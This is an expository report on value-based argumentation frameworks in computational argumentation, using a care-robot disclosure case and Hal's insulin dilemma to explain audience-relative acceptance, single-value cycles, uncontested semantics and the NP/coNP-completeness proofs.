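# Audience-relative acceptance and moral disagreement in value-based argumentation frameworks

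## Arguments, values and how one audience evaluates them

A value-based argumentation framework is a formal model of a dispute about what someone should do. It consists of a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, and a label on each argument naming the value that accepting it would promote, such as health, privacy or economic enterprise. People can agree on the arguments, attacks and labels and still disagree about the outcome, because whether an attack succeeds depends on how the person judging it ranks the values of the two arguments. Some arguments are acceptable under every ranking, some under only a few, and some under none.

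Value-based argumentation frameworks come from computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out the underlying theory of arguments and attacks, which did not include values. Bench-Capon added values in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), with moral and legal debate in mind, where two people can both reason without error and still disagree. Researchers have since applied the model to property law, public consultations on government policy and the decisions of software agents.

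### Attack and defence

Dung defines an argumentation framework without regard to what its arguments contain. A framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs drawn from AR. The pair (x, y) means that x attacks y. A framework can be drawn with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

His guiding idea is the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the second's government for refusing to recognise the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so neither speaker is ahead. Then the first speaker adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This third argument attacks the reply and is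 not itself attacked, so the first speaker wins.

Four definitions make this exact.

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
- An argument x is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker. In that case S defends x.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
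- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no larger admissible set contains it.

A preferred extension is a position that a person could hold without contradiction and defend against every objection raised. The quarrel has only one, consisting of the first speaker's two arguments.

Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be empty, as when the framework's only argument attacks itself. A framework may also have several preferred extensions. The standard example is the Nixon diamond, which consists of two arguments: Richard Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The arguments attack each other, so each defends itself and forms a preferred extension on its own. A credulous reasoner accepts an argument if at least one preferred extension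 contains it, and so finds either view of Nixon tenable. A sceptical reasoner accepts an argument only if every preferred extension contains it, and so accepts neither.

### Values and the defeat rule

With two preferred extensions, both positions are defensible, and Dung's theory provides no reason to choose between them. This matters little in the Nixon example, because one can find out what he believed. Disputes about action are harder to settle. In Bench-Capon's example, one person argues that the government should raise income tax to promote social equality. Another argues that it should not, because enterprise should be rewarded. The arguments conflict, and neither person is likely to withdraw theirs after hearing the other.

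In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon explains that the two sides agree on the predicted effects and value both equality and enterprise. They disagree only about which matters more. Each can even accept the other's argument. Someone who puts equality first may grant that it is right to reward enterprise, though not at equality's expense. Dung's definitions rule out that concession because an accepted set can never contain both an argument and its attacker. Bench-Capon took his remedy from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument's force depends on the audience it is addressed to.

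A value-based argumentation framework is an argumentation framework together with a set of values, a function val that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences. An audience is a consistent set of preferences between values, meaning that the preferences are transitive and never run in both directions between the same two values. An audience may leave some pairs unranked. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) use the term "specific audience" for one that ranks every pair and is therefore a total ordering.

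An attack that succeeds is a defeat, and the rule for it is this:

> x defeats y for audience R if and only if x attacks y and R does not prefer val(y) to val(x).

Under this rule, an attack fails only if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's value. The attack therefore succeeds if both arguments serve the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values.

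All of Dung's definitions then carry over with "defeats" in place of "attacks". A set is conflict-free for an audience if it contains no defeat between its members, an argument is acceptable if the set defeats each of its defeaters, and so on up to the preferred extension for that audience. In practice, one deletes the failed attacks and treats what is left as an ordinary Dung framework. If the audience has no preferences or the framework has only one value, no attacks are deleted and Dung's theory applies unchanged. If every argument has its own value, the model becomes the preference-based framework that Amgoud and Cayrol proposed in 1998. Bench-Capon expects real disputes to involve few values, often two, with many arguments sharing each, so that a single preference settles many attacks.

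The model leaves out much ordinary disagreement. Someone who opposes an argument of the form "do this, in these circumstances, because it will promote that good" can deny that the circumstances hold, deny that the action would have the effect, deny that the supposed good is good at all, or point to a weightier good that the action would rule out. Only the last objection depends on how values are ranked. Bench-Capon assumes that everyone regards every value in the framework as worth promoting, has the same list of arguments, and agrees which attacks which. He handles disputes over fact by treating fact as one more value, which all audiences rank first. The purpose of these strong assumptions is to ensure that any remaining disagreement between two people with settled rankings comes from the rankings.

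### The running case: a patient who skips doses

The rest of this report uses one invented case. A care robot learns that a patient is skipping medication and must decide whether to tell the doctor. Three values are at stake: health (H), privacy (P) and autonomy (A), meaning the patient's right to decide. Four arguments bear on the decision.

| Argument | Value | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
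| *t* | H | Tell the doctor: missed doses are dangerous | *s* |
| *s* | P | Keep silent: it is the patient's private matter | *t* |
| *c* | A | At admission the patient agreed to disclosure to the doctor | *s*, *d* |
| *d* | A | Tell nobody: the patient has chosen secrecy | *t* |

The arguments *t* and *s* support opposite actions, so each attacks the other. The argument *d* attacks *t* because a wish for secrecy is a reason against telling. No argument attacks *c*, the patient's agreement at admission. *c* attacks *s* because a matter the patient has agreed to share with the doctor is hardly private from the doctor, and it attacks *d* because it contradicts the claim that the patient has chosen secrecy.

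If we ignore the values, the robot should speak up. Nothing attacks *c*, so *c* is accepted. It attacks both *s* and *d*, the only attackers of *t*, and so it defends *t*. The only preferred extension is {*c*, *t*}.

Suppose an audience ranks privacy first, health second and autonomy last (P > H > A). The defeat rule applies to each of the framework's five attacks in turn.

| Attack | Attacker's value | Target's value | Does the audience prefer the target's value? | Outcome |
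|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* on *s* | H | P | Yes | Fails |
| *s* on *t* | P | H | No | Succeeds |
| *c* on *s* | A | P | Yes | Fails |
| *c* on *d* | A | A | No, the values are the same | Succeeds |
| *d* on *t* | A | H | Yes | Fails |

Two defeats are left: *s* defeats *t*, and *c* defeats *d*.

### One extension for each total ordering

With so few defeats one can see the answer at a glance. For larger frameworks Bench-Capon gives a procedure, which he calls EXTEND and which starts once the failed attacks are out of the way:

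1. Accept every argument that no remaining argument defeats.
2. Delete the accepted arguments from the framework, along with every argument that they defeat.
3. Repeat on what remains, and stop when a pass finds nothing new to accept.

For the audience P > H > A, the first pass accepts *s* and *c*, then deletes *t*, which *s* defeats, and *d*, which *c* defeats. No arguments remain, so the preferred extension is {*c*, *s*}. The version without values takes two passes. The first accepts *c* and deletes *s* and *d*, which leaves *t* with no attacker, so the second accepts *t*.

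The result is a defensible position because each accepted argument either had no defeaters to begin with or lost them all in earlier passes, when arguments already accepted defeated them. No deleted argument could be added to the set without a conflict, since an accepted argument defeats it. The procedure is also fast, because it removes each argument only once and examines each defeat a fixed number of times. For a total ordering, Bench-Capon and colleagues put the running time at O(n + m) for a framework with n arguments and m attacks, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the framework.

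The procedure gets stuck only if every remaining argument has a remaining defeater. In a finite framework, this requires a cycle of defeats, because if we trace back from an argument to one that defeats it, then to one that defeats that, and so on, we must eventually reach some argument twice. The procedure can therefore get stuck only if some cycle of attacks is still a cycle of defeats once an audience has ranked the values.

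A cycle of attacks containing two or more values breaks for any audience that ranks the values in a total order. Let v be the value in the cycle that the audience ranks lowest. Some argument with value v must attack an argument with a different value, since otherwise every argument in the cycle would have value v. The audience prefers that other value to v, so the attack fails and the cycle breaks. The only cycle of attacks in the running case is between *t* and *s*. Under P > H > A, *t* has the lower-ranked value, health, so its attack on *s* fails.

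If every cycle of attacks contains at least two values, no total ordering of the values leaves a cycle of defeats. The rest of the proof follows from an older theorem of Dung's. He showed that a framework with no endless chain of attackers has exactly one preferred extension, and that this extension is stable, meaning that it attacks every argument outside it. The theorem applies here because a finite framework without cycles has no endless chains. The extension is also non-empty, because at least one argument in such a framework has no defeater, and the first pass adds it to the extension. Once a total ordering is fixed, therefore, credulous and sceptical acceptance coincide, and any argument that is not accepted is defeated by one that is.

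The theorem needs the restriction to total orderings, though it has sometimes been stated without it. In 2003 Bench-Capon stated it for any audience, and his definition of an audience's preferences does not require them to cover every pair of values. But his proof relies on finding the least preferred value in a cycle, which a cycle may lack if the audience's ranking has gaps. Suppose that *t* and *s* were the only arguments and that an audience did not rank health against privacy. Both attacks would succeed, and there would be two preferred extensions, {*t*} and {*s*}, as in the Nixon example. The 2007 paper confines the result to total orderings and notes in a footnote that it fails for audiences in general. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2020 survey, *Value-based Argumentation*, returns to the broader wording.

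### Cycles inside a single value

The proof cannot cover a cycle whose arguments all serve the same value, because no ranking of values can break one. The running case would contain such a cycle if someone objected that the patient's present wish for secrecy revokes the agreement made at admission, and so added an attack from *d* on *c*. Both arguments serve autonomy, so each would defeat the other for every audience. Under P > H > A there would be two preferred extensions, {*c*, *s*} and {*d*, *s*}. The open question would be what the patient now wants, and ranking autonomy higher or lower would not answer it.

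Bench-Capon and his co-authors exclude these cycles by requiring every cycle of attacks to contain at least two values. They regard a violation as a sign that whoever drew up the framework made a mistake. An even cycle within one value, like the one between *c* and *d*, is a dilemma, with two consistent ways out and no ground in the framework for choosing either. An odd cycle within one value is a paradox, in which no argument is acceptable.

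Bench-Capon (2016), in *Dilemmas and paradoxes*, defends this reading with variations on the liar paradox. If John and Mary each say that the other is speaking falsely, a listener can believe either one, and the only difficulty is choosing which. In a version with a third speaker, John denies what Robin says, Mary denies what John says and Robin denies what Mary says. A listener who trusts Mary must reject what John says, but that removes the only ground for doubting Robin, who contradicts Mary. Starting with John or Robin leads to the same problem. The problem also affects arguments outside the cycle. If John's word is the only evidence for where he comes from, and Mary's denial attacks it, a listener who cannot accept Mary's denial still has no good reason to take John's word. Bench-Capon thinks this is the right result.

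Bench-Capon concedes that other logicians, including John Pollock, had different intuitions. He says his own come mostly from legal argument, where somebody has to decide for one party. Dung poses a harder objection on odd cycles. He imagines a matchmaking problem in which anyone may marry anyone, and three people form a love triangle. The first loves the second, the second loves the third, and the third loves the first. No stable marriage is possible for any of them, and the corresponding framework has no stable extension. Dung concludes that the framework is sound and that some real situations have no stable solution. Bench-Capon knew this argument when he wrote in 2003, and he answered that paradoxes are "best avoided" when people are weighing values.

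Dung and Bench-Capon can both be right, since Dung was describing situations and Bench-Capon was advising people on how to prepare their reasons before they act. Excluding cycles within a single value makes sense as advice, because people should settle whether a new wish revokes an old agreement before they ask how much autonomy matters. But neither the advice nor the ranking of values helps them settle it. Bench-Capon also makes an exception for factual claims. When two of them contradict each other, they form a cycle within the value of fact, and he allows that cycle and accepts that there may be more than one extension.

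### Accepting an argument together with its attacker

The extension for P > H > A is {*c*, *s*}. Although *c* attacks *s*, the set is conflict-free for this audience because the attack fails. Bench-Capon and colleagues paraphrase such a pair as "even though y, I will accept x". In the running case, this means that even though the patient agreed to disclosure when admitted, the robot should still keep silent because privacy matters more.

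This audience accepts *c* because the agreement is real and nothing in the framework refutes it. Since *c* still defeats *d*, the reasons the robot can give for keeping silent are limited. It may say that it was protecting the patient's privacy, but it may not cite the patient's choice of secrecy, because this audience rejects that argument.

Still, the robot cannot both tell the doctor and say nothing, so it needs to know which arguments in the extension to act on. In the 2007 paper, these are the effective arguments, meaning those in the extension whose attacks all succeed. In the running case, *s* attacks only *t*, and that attack succeeds, so *s* is effective. The argument *c* attacks both *d* and *s*, but its attack on *s* fails, so *c* is not effective. The robot therefore acts on *s* and says nothing.

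Two properties follow from the definition of an effective argument. First, no effective argument attacks another. Suppose that x and y are both in the extension and x attacks y. The attack must have failed, because no member of the extension defeats another, so x is not effective. Second, if the ordering is total and the framework has no single-value cycles, at least one argument is effective. Consider the arguments that serve the highest-ranked value present in the framework. Only arguments of that value can defeat them, and they form no cycle among themselves, so at least one of them has no defeater and belongs to the extension. None of its attacks can fail, because the audience prefers no other value in the framework to its own.

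The definition is slightly too strict. Suppose that x is in the extension and attacks y, that the attack fails because the audience prefers y's value, and that another accepted argument, z, defeats y. Then y is rejected and x need not conflict with any accepted argument, but x still does not count as effective because its attack on y failed. Counting only failed attacks on accepted arguments would fix this, and the first proof above would still hold.

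Amgoud and Vesic proposed another way of dealing with failed attacks in 2011. When an argument resists an attack, it also defeats its attacker, which reverses the direction of the attack. The arguments in an accepted set then never attack one another, and there is no need to separate the effective arguments from the rest. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reject this approach because it no longer distinguishes a defeated argument from one that people must acknowledge even though they do not follow it.

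The running case supports them. Reversing the three failed attacks under P > H > A makes *s* defeat *c* as well as *t*. This leaves *d* with no defeater, so the extension becomes {*s*, *d*}. The robot still keeps silent, but the extension no longer includes the patient's agreement at admission. It now includes the claim that the patient chose secrecy, which the agreement had ruled out. It is hard to see why preferring privacy to autonomy should change anyone's mind about what the patient decided.

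An argument that people acknowledge but do not follow can also affect what they do. In their survey, Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider whether the British government should install speed cameras to reduce road deaths. For an audience that ranks saving life above civil liberty, the objection that cameras intrude on privacy is undefeated but does not defeat the argument for cameras, so the government installs them. If there is also money to educate motorists, which would save lives without the intrusion, the arguments for cameras and for education attack each other. Both serve the value of life, so they form a single-value dilemma, which no ranking of values can settle. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the privacy objection to choose education, because the audience then does not have to accept both the objection and an argument it attacks.

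## Testing whether some or every value ordering accepts an argument

A single audience's preferred extension contains the arguments that follow from that audience's ranking of the values. To find which arguments depend on the ranking, one has to compare the extensions for different orderings. The running case has three values and therefore six total orderings, which give the following results.

| Ordering | Attacks that fail | Preferred extension |
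|---|---|---|
| P > H > A | *t* on *s*, *c* on *s*, *d* on *t* | {*c*, *s*} |
| P > A > H | *t* on *s*, *c* on *s* | {*c*, *s*} |
| H > P > A | *s* on *t*, *c* on *s*, *d* on *t* | {*c*, *t*} |
| H > A > P | *s* on *t*, *d* on *t* | {*c*, *t*} |
| A > H > P | *s* on *t* | {*c*, *t*} |
| A > P > H | *t* on *s* | {*c*, *t*} |

The robot keeps silent if the audience ranks privacy first and tells the doctor otherwise. In the last row, it tells the doctor even though the audience ranks privacy above health. Both *s* and *d* defeat *t* there, but *c* defeats both of them, because the audience ranks autonomy highest and the patient agreed to disclosure. If an audience ranks health first, *t* is accepted even without *c*, since neither *s* nor *d* can defeat it.

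### The three classes

An argument is objectively accepted if it belongs to the preferred extension under every total ordering, subjectively accepted if it does under at least one, and indefensible if it does under none. In the running case, *c* is objectively accepted, and *d* is indefensible because *c* serves the same value and so defeats it under every ordering. Four orderings accept *t* and two accept *s*. These counts don't measure how many people accept each argument, because people need not hold the six orderings in equal numbers.

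Calling an argument "objectively" acceptable means only that it is accepted under every ranking of these values, given these arguments and attacks. Bench-Capon and colleagues also apply the definitions to only the orderings that respect some already fixed preferences.

The literature uses "subjectively" in two ways. Bench-Capon's formal definition of 2003 requires acceptance by at least one audience, so every objectively accepted argument is also subjectively accepted. *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2004) reserves the word for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject, which excludes objectively accepted ones. Neither paper is consistent, since the main theorem of 2003 uses the narrower sense and the 2004 paper defines a computational problem called "subjective acceptance" in which one accepting audience is enough. Later work on computation,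 such as Ordyniak, Szeider and Kim (2011), uses the broader sense. That sense is more convenient, and arguments like *t* and *s* can be called "accepted by some orderings only".

An argument that nothing attacks is objectively accepted. Bench-Capon points out that if every argument has a different value, no attacked argument can be objectively accepted, because some audience will rank the attacker's value first and nothing can then defeat the attacker.

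The same reasoning gives a quick check for any framework without single-value cycles. If an audience ranks an attacker's value first, only an argument that serves the same value can defeat that attacker. So an objectively accepted argument must have, for each of its attackers, a defender that serves the attacker's value.

The argument *t* fails this check. Nothing in the running case attacks *s* on grounds of privacy, so someone who cares most about privacy has no reason to reject *s*. Suppose someone argued that telling the doctor keeps the matter private because the doctor is bound to confidentiality. That argument would serve privacy and attack *s*, and if nothing attacked it, every ordering would accept *t*.

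### A cycle of three arguments

Passing the check is not always enough, and testing every ordering becomes slow as the number of values grows. Ten values have more than 3.6 million orderings. Some frameworks allow a shortcut, which can be shown with Dunne and Bench-Capon's example, a standard puzzle in ethics. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can survive only by breaking into the house of Carla, another diabetic, and using hers.

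| Argument | Value | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *danger* | Life | Hal should not take the insulin, because he may endanger Carla | none |
| *need* | Life | Hal may take it, because he will otherwise die, while the threat to Carla is only potential | *danger*, *replace* |
| *owner* | Property | Hal must not take it, because it belongs to Carla | *need* |
| *replace* | Property | Hal must replace it once the emergency is over | *owner* |

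*Need* attacks *replace* on the grounds that Hal would be right to save his life even if he could never replace the insulin, so he has no strict duty to replace it. Three of the arguments form a cycle, in which *need* attacks *replace*, *replace* attacks *owner*, and *owner* attacks *need*.

If life ranks above property, the attack of *owner* on *need* fails. Then *need* defeats *danger* and *replace*, which leaves *owner* without a defeater, and the extension is {*need*, *owner*}. This audience accepts that the insulin is Carla's but still lets Hal take it. If property ranks above life, the attack of *need* on *replace* fails instead. Then *replace* defeats *owner*, so nothing is left to defeat *need*, and the extension is {*need*, *replace*}. This audience lets Hal take the insulin because he will make up for the loss.

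Both audiences accept *need*, so it is objectively accepted, even though another argument attacks it and it does not attack back. Neither audience accepts *danger*, so it is indefensible. Each of the two property arguments is accepted by only one audience.

The result for *need* holds in any cycle of three arguments with two values. The argument whose value differs from that of the other two is objectively accepted. If an audience ranks its value higher, the attack on it fails. If an audience ranks its value lower, it cannot defeat the next argument in the cycle, and that next argument then defeats the one attacking the accepted argument.

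### Counting along chains

Bench-Capon generalised this reasoning to any framework in which no argument has more than one attacker and no cycle consists only of arguments with the same value. He starts from argument chains, which are sequences of arguments with the same value in which each argument after the first is attacked only by its predecessor. Attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed, so the status of the first argument determines the status of the rest. If the first is accepted, all the odd-numbered arguments are accepted and the even-numbered ones are rejected. If the first is rejected, the pattern is reversed.

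To classify an argument, one works backwards from it. The argument is the last member of a chain of arguments that share its value. If an argument with a different value attacks the first member of that chain, the attacker is the last member of a second chain. The first member of the second chain may also have an attacker, and so on. Bench-Capon calls this series of chains a line of argument. The line ends when there is no further attacker, or when the next attacker has a value that has already occurred in the line.

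The line can stop at a repeated value without changing the result. A distant chain can affect the argument only if every attack between the chains along the line succeeds, which requires each attacking chain's value to rank above the value of the chain it attacks. If a value occurred twice, it would have to rank above itself, which is impossible.

By the theorem, the class then depends on whether certain numbers are odd or even. A chain is odd if it has an odd number of members.

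- If no chain behind the argument's own chain is odd, the argument is objectively accepted when it has an odd position in its own chain and indefensible when it has an even one.
- If any chain behind the argument's own chain is odd, the argument is accepted by some orderings only.

To see why, suppose first that every chain behind the argument's own is even. Fix an ordering and go back along the line to the first place where an attack from behind fails or is missing. The chain that begins there has an accepted first member. Because the chain is even, its last member is rejected and cannot defeat anything. The next chain forward therefore also has an accepted first member, and this continues up to the argument's own chain. Whether the argument is accepted then depends only on its position in that chain, whatever the ordering.

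Now suppose that at least one chain is odd. Some audience ranks the value of the odd chain nearest the argument highest, and ranks the values between that chain and the argument in descending order. This audience accepts the odd chain's last member, which defeats the first member of the next chain toward the argument. That reverses which members are accepted and which are rejected in every chain from there up to and including the argument's own. There is no reversal for an audience that ranks the argument's own value highest, so one of these two audiences accepts the argument and the other rejects it.

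Every argument in Hal's case has exactly one attacker, so the theorem covers all four. The argument *need* is alone in its chain, and the chain behind it has two members, *replace* and *owner*. Because *need* is in an odd position and has only an even chain behind it, it is objectively accepted. *Danger* has the same chain behind it but comes second, after *need*, so it is indefensible. *Replace* and *owner* both have an odd chain behind them, consisting of *need* alone, so each is accepted under some orderings but not others.

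In a four-argument cycle with two values, which arguments are accepted depends on how the values are arranged. If the values alternate around the cycle, or if three arguments share one value, every chain is odd and every argument is accepted under only some orderings. If the arguments form two adjacent pairs, each with its own value, both chains are even. The first argument in each pair is then objectively accepted and the second is indefensible, so two people who rank the values in opposite ways still agree about all four arguments.

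In the running case, counting works for *c* and *d*, which form a two-member chain that no outside argument attacks, but not for *s* and *t*, which have two attackers each. An ordering that removes one attacker may also disable the defence against another, so one cannot assess each line of argument separately and add up the results.

In 2002, Bench-Capon gave rules for arguments with several attackers in frameworks with two values. Jeromela (2019), in *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, noticed that Bench-Capon's examples rely on a looser notion of chain than his definition allows, and supplied a definition that fits them. This correction matters little in practice, since two values have only two orderings and computing both extensions is easier than applying the rules.

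### Why these are not credulous and sceptical acceptance

Subjective and objective acceptance depend on whether some or every value ordering accepts an argument. Each ordering deletes different attacks, so testing for either one means comparing extensions of different frameworks. Dung's credulous and sceptical acceptance are similar, but they depend on whether some or every extension of one fixed framework contains the argument.

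The running case gives different results with and without values. Without values, its only preferred extension is {*c*, *t*}, so *t* is sceptically accepted and *s* is not even credulously accepted. With values, *s* replaces *t* in the preferred extension whenever privacy ranks first.

Bench-Capon and colleagues proved the general point in 2007 with three small frameworks, each with two values, here called red and blue. The argument *y* may serve either value in the second row, and *x* may do so in the third.

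| Values and attacks | Extension without values | Red first | Blue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (red) attacks *z* (blue), *z* attacks *y* (blue), *y* attacks *x* | empty | {*x*, *y*} | {*x*, *z*} |
| *z* (blue) attacks *x* (red), *x* attacks *y* | {*y*, *z*} | {*x*, *z*} | {*y*, *z*} |
| *u* (red) attacks *y* (blue), *w* (blue) attacks *z* (red), *y* and *z* both attack *x* | {*u*, *w*, *x*} | {*u*, *w*, *z*} | {*u*, *w*, *y*} |

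The cycle in the top row has the same form as the one in Hal's case. Under Dung's theory, no argument in it is accepted, yet *x* is objectively accepted. In the middle row, *y* is sceptically accepted because *z* defends it. But for an audience that ranks red first, *z* does not defeat *x*, so that audience does not accept *y*.

In the bottom row, *x* is sceptically accepted without values but indefensible with them. *x* can be read as a proposal that faces two objections, *y* and *z*, each with a reply. The reply to the blue objection appeals to red, and the reply to the red objection appeals to blue. Whichever value ranks higher, the objection that appeals to it stands, because the reply appeals to the lower-ranked value. Someone who defends the proposal with both replies is therefore ranking red above blue and also blue above red, an inconsistency that a framework without values cannot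 show.

The three frameworks together show that subjective or even objective acceptance does not imply credulous acceptance, and that sceptical acceptance does not imply subjective acceptance. Running a standard test on the framework without its values therefore does not determine whether an argument is subjectively or objectively accepted. Another approach keeps the values and changes the framework. Modgil and Bench-Capon's *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* showed how to rewrite frameworks that include reasoning about value orderings as ordinary Dung frameworks.

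The comparison also shows why the definitions must cover only total orderings, although Bench-Capon's 2003 wording refers to all audiences. An audience with no preferences deletes no attacks. If it counted, an objectively accepted argument would also have to be sceptically accepted without values, and *need* would no longer be objectively accepted. Bench-Capon's three-argument cycle would also no longer be an example of objective acceptance, though he offers it as one.

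### Agreement that rests on shared reasons

The two audiences in Hal's case agree that he may take the insulin, but for different reasons. The audience that puts life first accepts *need* without further support. The other audience needs *replace* to answer the objection that the insulin is Carla's, but the first audience rejects *replace*, so they could not agree on a joint justification.

In *Uncontested Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation*, Dunne proposed a stricter class to separate such cases from fuller agreement. A set of arguments is an uncontested extension if every member is objectively accepted and the set is admissible in Dung's original sense, which counts all attacks and ignores values. An argument is uncontested if it belongs to such a set. Dunne modelled this definition on "ideal" acceptance in frameworks without values, where an argument must belong to an admissible set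 containing only sceptically accepted arguments.

When all orderings count, half of the new requirement is met automatically, because objectively accepted arguments never attack one another. If one did attack another, the attack would succeed under some ordering that did not prefer the target's value, and that ordering's extension could not contain both. Dunne also requires that uncontested arguments defend themselves, so each attacker of an uncontested argument must face a counterattack from an uncontested argument.

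Combining two uncontested extensions therefore always yields another, because their members can't conflict and each extension still defends its own. This means every framework has a single largest uncontested extension, possibly empty. Dunne proves that this also holds when some preferences are fixed in advance. In that case, objectively accepted arguments can attack one another and the proof is harder.

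In Hal's case the largest uncontested extension is empty, because the only objectively accepted argument, *need*, cannot defend itself against *owner*. In the four-argument cycle made up of two adjacent pairs, the two objectively accepted arguments defend each other, so both are uncontested. Without values, that cycle has two preferred extensions with no arguments in common, so none of its arguments is ideally accepted.

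On Dunne's reading, audiences accept an objectively accepted argument for different reasons when it falls outside the uncontested set. This holds for *need*. The converse is less secure, because the test for admissibility counts attacks that some audiences would dismiss. Suppose that *y* attacks *x*, that *w* attacks *y*, and that all three have the value red. An unattacked blue argument, *z*, attacks both *y* and *w*. Both orderings accept *x* and *z*, and ignoring values, *z* defends *x* against *y*, so {*x*, *z*} is uncontested. But the two audiences still accept *x* for different reasons. If red comes first, *z*'s attack on *y* fails and *x* needs *w* to defend it. If blue comes first, *z* defeats *w* and defends *x* itself.

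Dunne mentions a stricter definition that requires the set to be admissible under each ordering separately. This always gives a subset of the largest uncontested extension. In the example above, it keeps *z* and drops *x*. It seems the better test if the aim is a justification that everyone could accept, though Dunne left its properties for later work. Both definitions give the same result for the robot and its patient. Nothing attacks *c*, the patient's agreement at admission, so it is common ground under either definition, and no other argument is.

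## How hard the tests are, and when they become easy

The running case has six orderings, few enough to check by hand. Each added value multiplies that number, so for larger disputes it matters whether a faster test can classify an argument without checking every ordering. Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in 2004 that there is probably no such test that works in general. They found a way to turn logical formulas into value-based argumentation frameworks, so a fast test for acceptance would also give a fast method for a problem in logic, and decades of attempts have failed to find one.

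### Answers that are easy to check

Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The EXTEND procedure takes polynomial time, but trying every ordering of the values takes longer, because k values have k! orderings (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), and k! grows faster than any fixed power of k.

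An ordering that makes an argument accepted is easy to check, even when it is hard to find. For example, one run of EXTEND confirms that *s* is accepted under P > H > A, which proves that *s* is subjectively accepted. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Subjective acceptance is in NP because an accepting ordering is such a proof.

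For objective acceptance, a "no" answer has a short proof, since one ordering that rejects *t* shows that not every ordering accepts it. A single ordering can't prove a "yes" answer for *c*, because every ordering must accept *c*. Problems in which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof form the class coNP.

Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete and that deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of NP, including many problems in scheduling, routing and circuit design. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved this. coNP-completeness is defined the same way, with coNP in place of NP.

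### Turning a formula into a dispute

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a formula such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z)". Each bracket is a clause of three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes every clause true.

Given a formula with n variables and m clauses, the construction goes as follows.

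- Each variable gets four arguments in a cycle: *p* attacks *q*, *q* attacks *p′*, *p′* attacks *q′*, and *q′* attacks *p*. The arguments *p* and *p′* serve a value called pos, and *q* and *q′* serve a value called neg. Every variable has its own pos and its own neg.
- Each clause gets one argument. If the clause contains a variable, that variable's *p* attacks the clause argument. If it contains the variable's negation, the variable's *q* attacks it.
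- The whole formula gets one argument, Φ, and every clause argument attacks Φ. The clause arguments and Φ all serve one further value, con.

This makes 4n + m + 1 arguments and 2n + 1 values. The claim is that Φ is accepted under some ordering of the values exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Which arguments an audience accepts in each cycle depends on how it ranks pos and neg. If pos ranks above neg, the attacks by *q* and *q′* inside the cycle fail, so the audience accepts *p* and *p′* and rejects *q* and *q′*. If neg ranks above pos, the reverse holds. No audience with a total ordering of the values accepts both *p* and *q*, just as no variable is both true and false. Two arguments that attack each other would also work. In the running case, *t* and *s* on their own would be such a pair, and which one the audience accepts would depend on how it ranks health and privacy.

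Suppose some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables satisfies the formula. Take an audience that ranks pos above neg for each true variable, neg above pos for each false one, and con last. Every clause contains a true literal, so the audience accepts an argument that attacks the clause argument, and the attack succeeds because con ranks last. Accepted arguments therefore defeat every attacker of Φ, so the audience accepts Φ.

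Suppose instead that some audience accepts Φ. The clause arguments have the same value as Φ, so their attacks on it succeed under every ordering. To accept Φ, the audience must therefore accept some *p* or *q* that defeats each clause argument. We make a variable true if its *p* defeats a clause argument and false if its *q* does. No variable is made both true and false, because the audience never accepts both its *p* and its *q*. Any remaining variable can take either truth value. Every clause then contains a true literal, so the formula is satisfiable.

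The framework is only a few times larger than the formula, so writing it down takes little time. A fast test for subjective acceptance would therefore give a fast test for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

### A formula that cannot be true

The smallest contradiction, "z and not z", illustrates the construction. Its clauses have one literal each, but Dunne and Bench-Capon note that the method extends to clauses of any length. The formula has one variable and two clauses, so its framework has seven arguments and three values. The clause arguments are *C1* (for "z") and *C2* (for "not z"). *p* attacks *C1*, *q* attacks *C2*, and both clause arguments attack Φ.

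| Ordering | Preferred extension | Arguments that defeat Φ |
|---|---|---|
| pos > neg > con | {*p*, *p′*, *C2*} | *C2* |
| pos > con > neg | {*p*, *p′*, *C2*} | *C2* |
| neg > pos > con | {*q*, *q′*, *C1*} | *C1* |
| neg > con > pos | {*q*, *q′*, *C1*} | *C1* |
| con > pos > neg | {*p*, *p′*, *C1*, *C2*} | *C1*, *C2* |
| con > neg > pos | {*q*, *q′*, *C1*, *C2*} | *C1*, *C2* |

Φ is indefensible because an audience must rank pos above neg to reject *C1* and neg above pos to reject *C2*. If we delete *C2*, the remaining formula, "z", is satisfiable, and the two audiences that rank pos first accept Φ.

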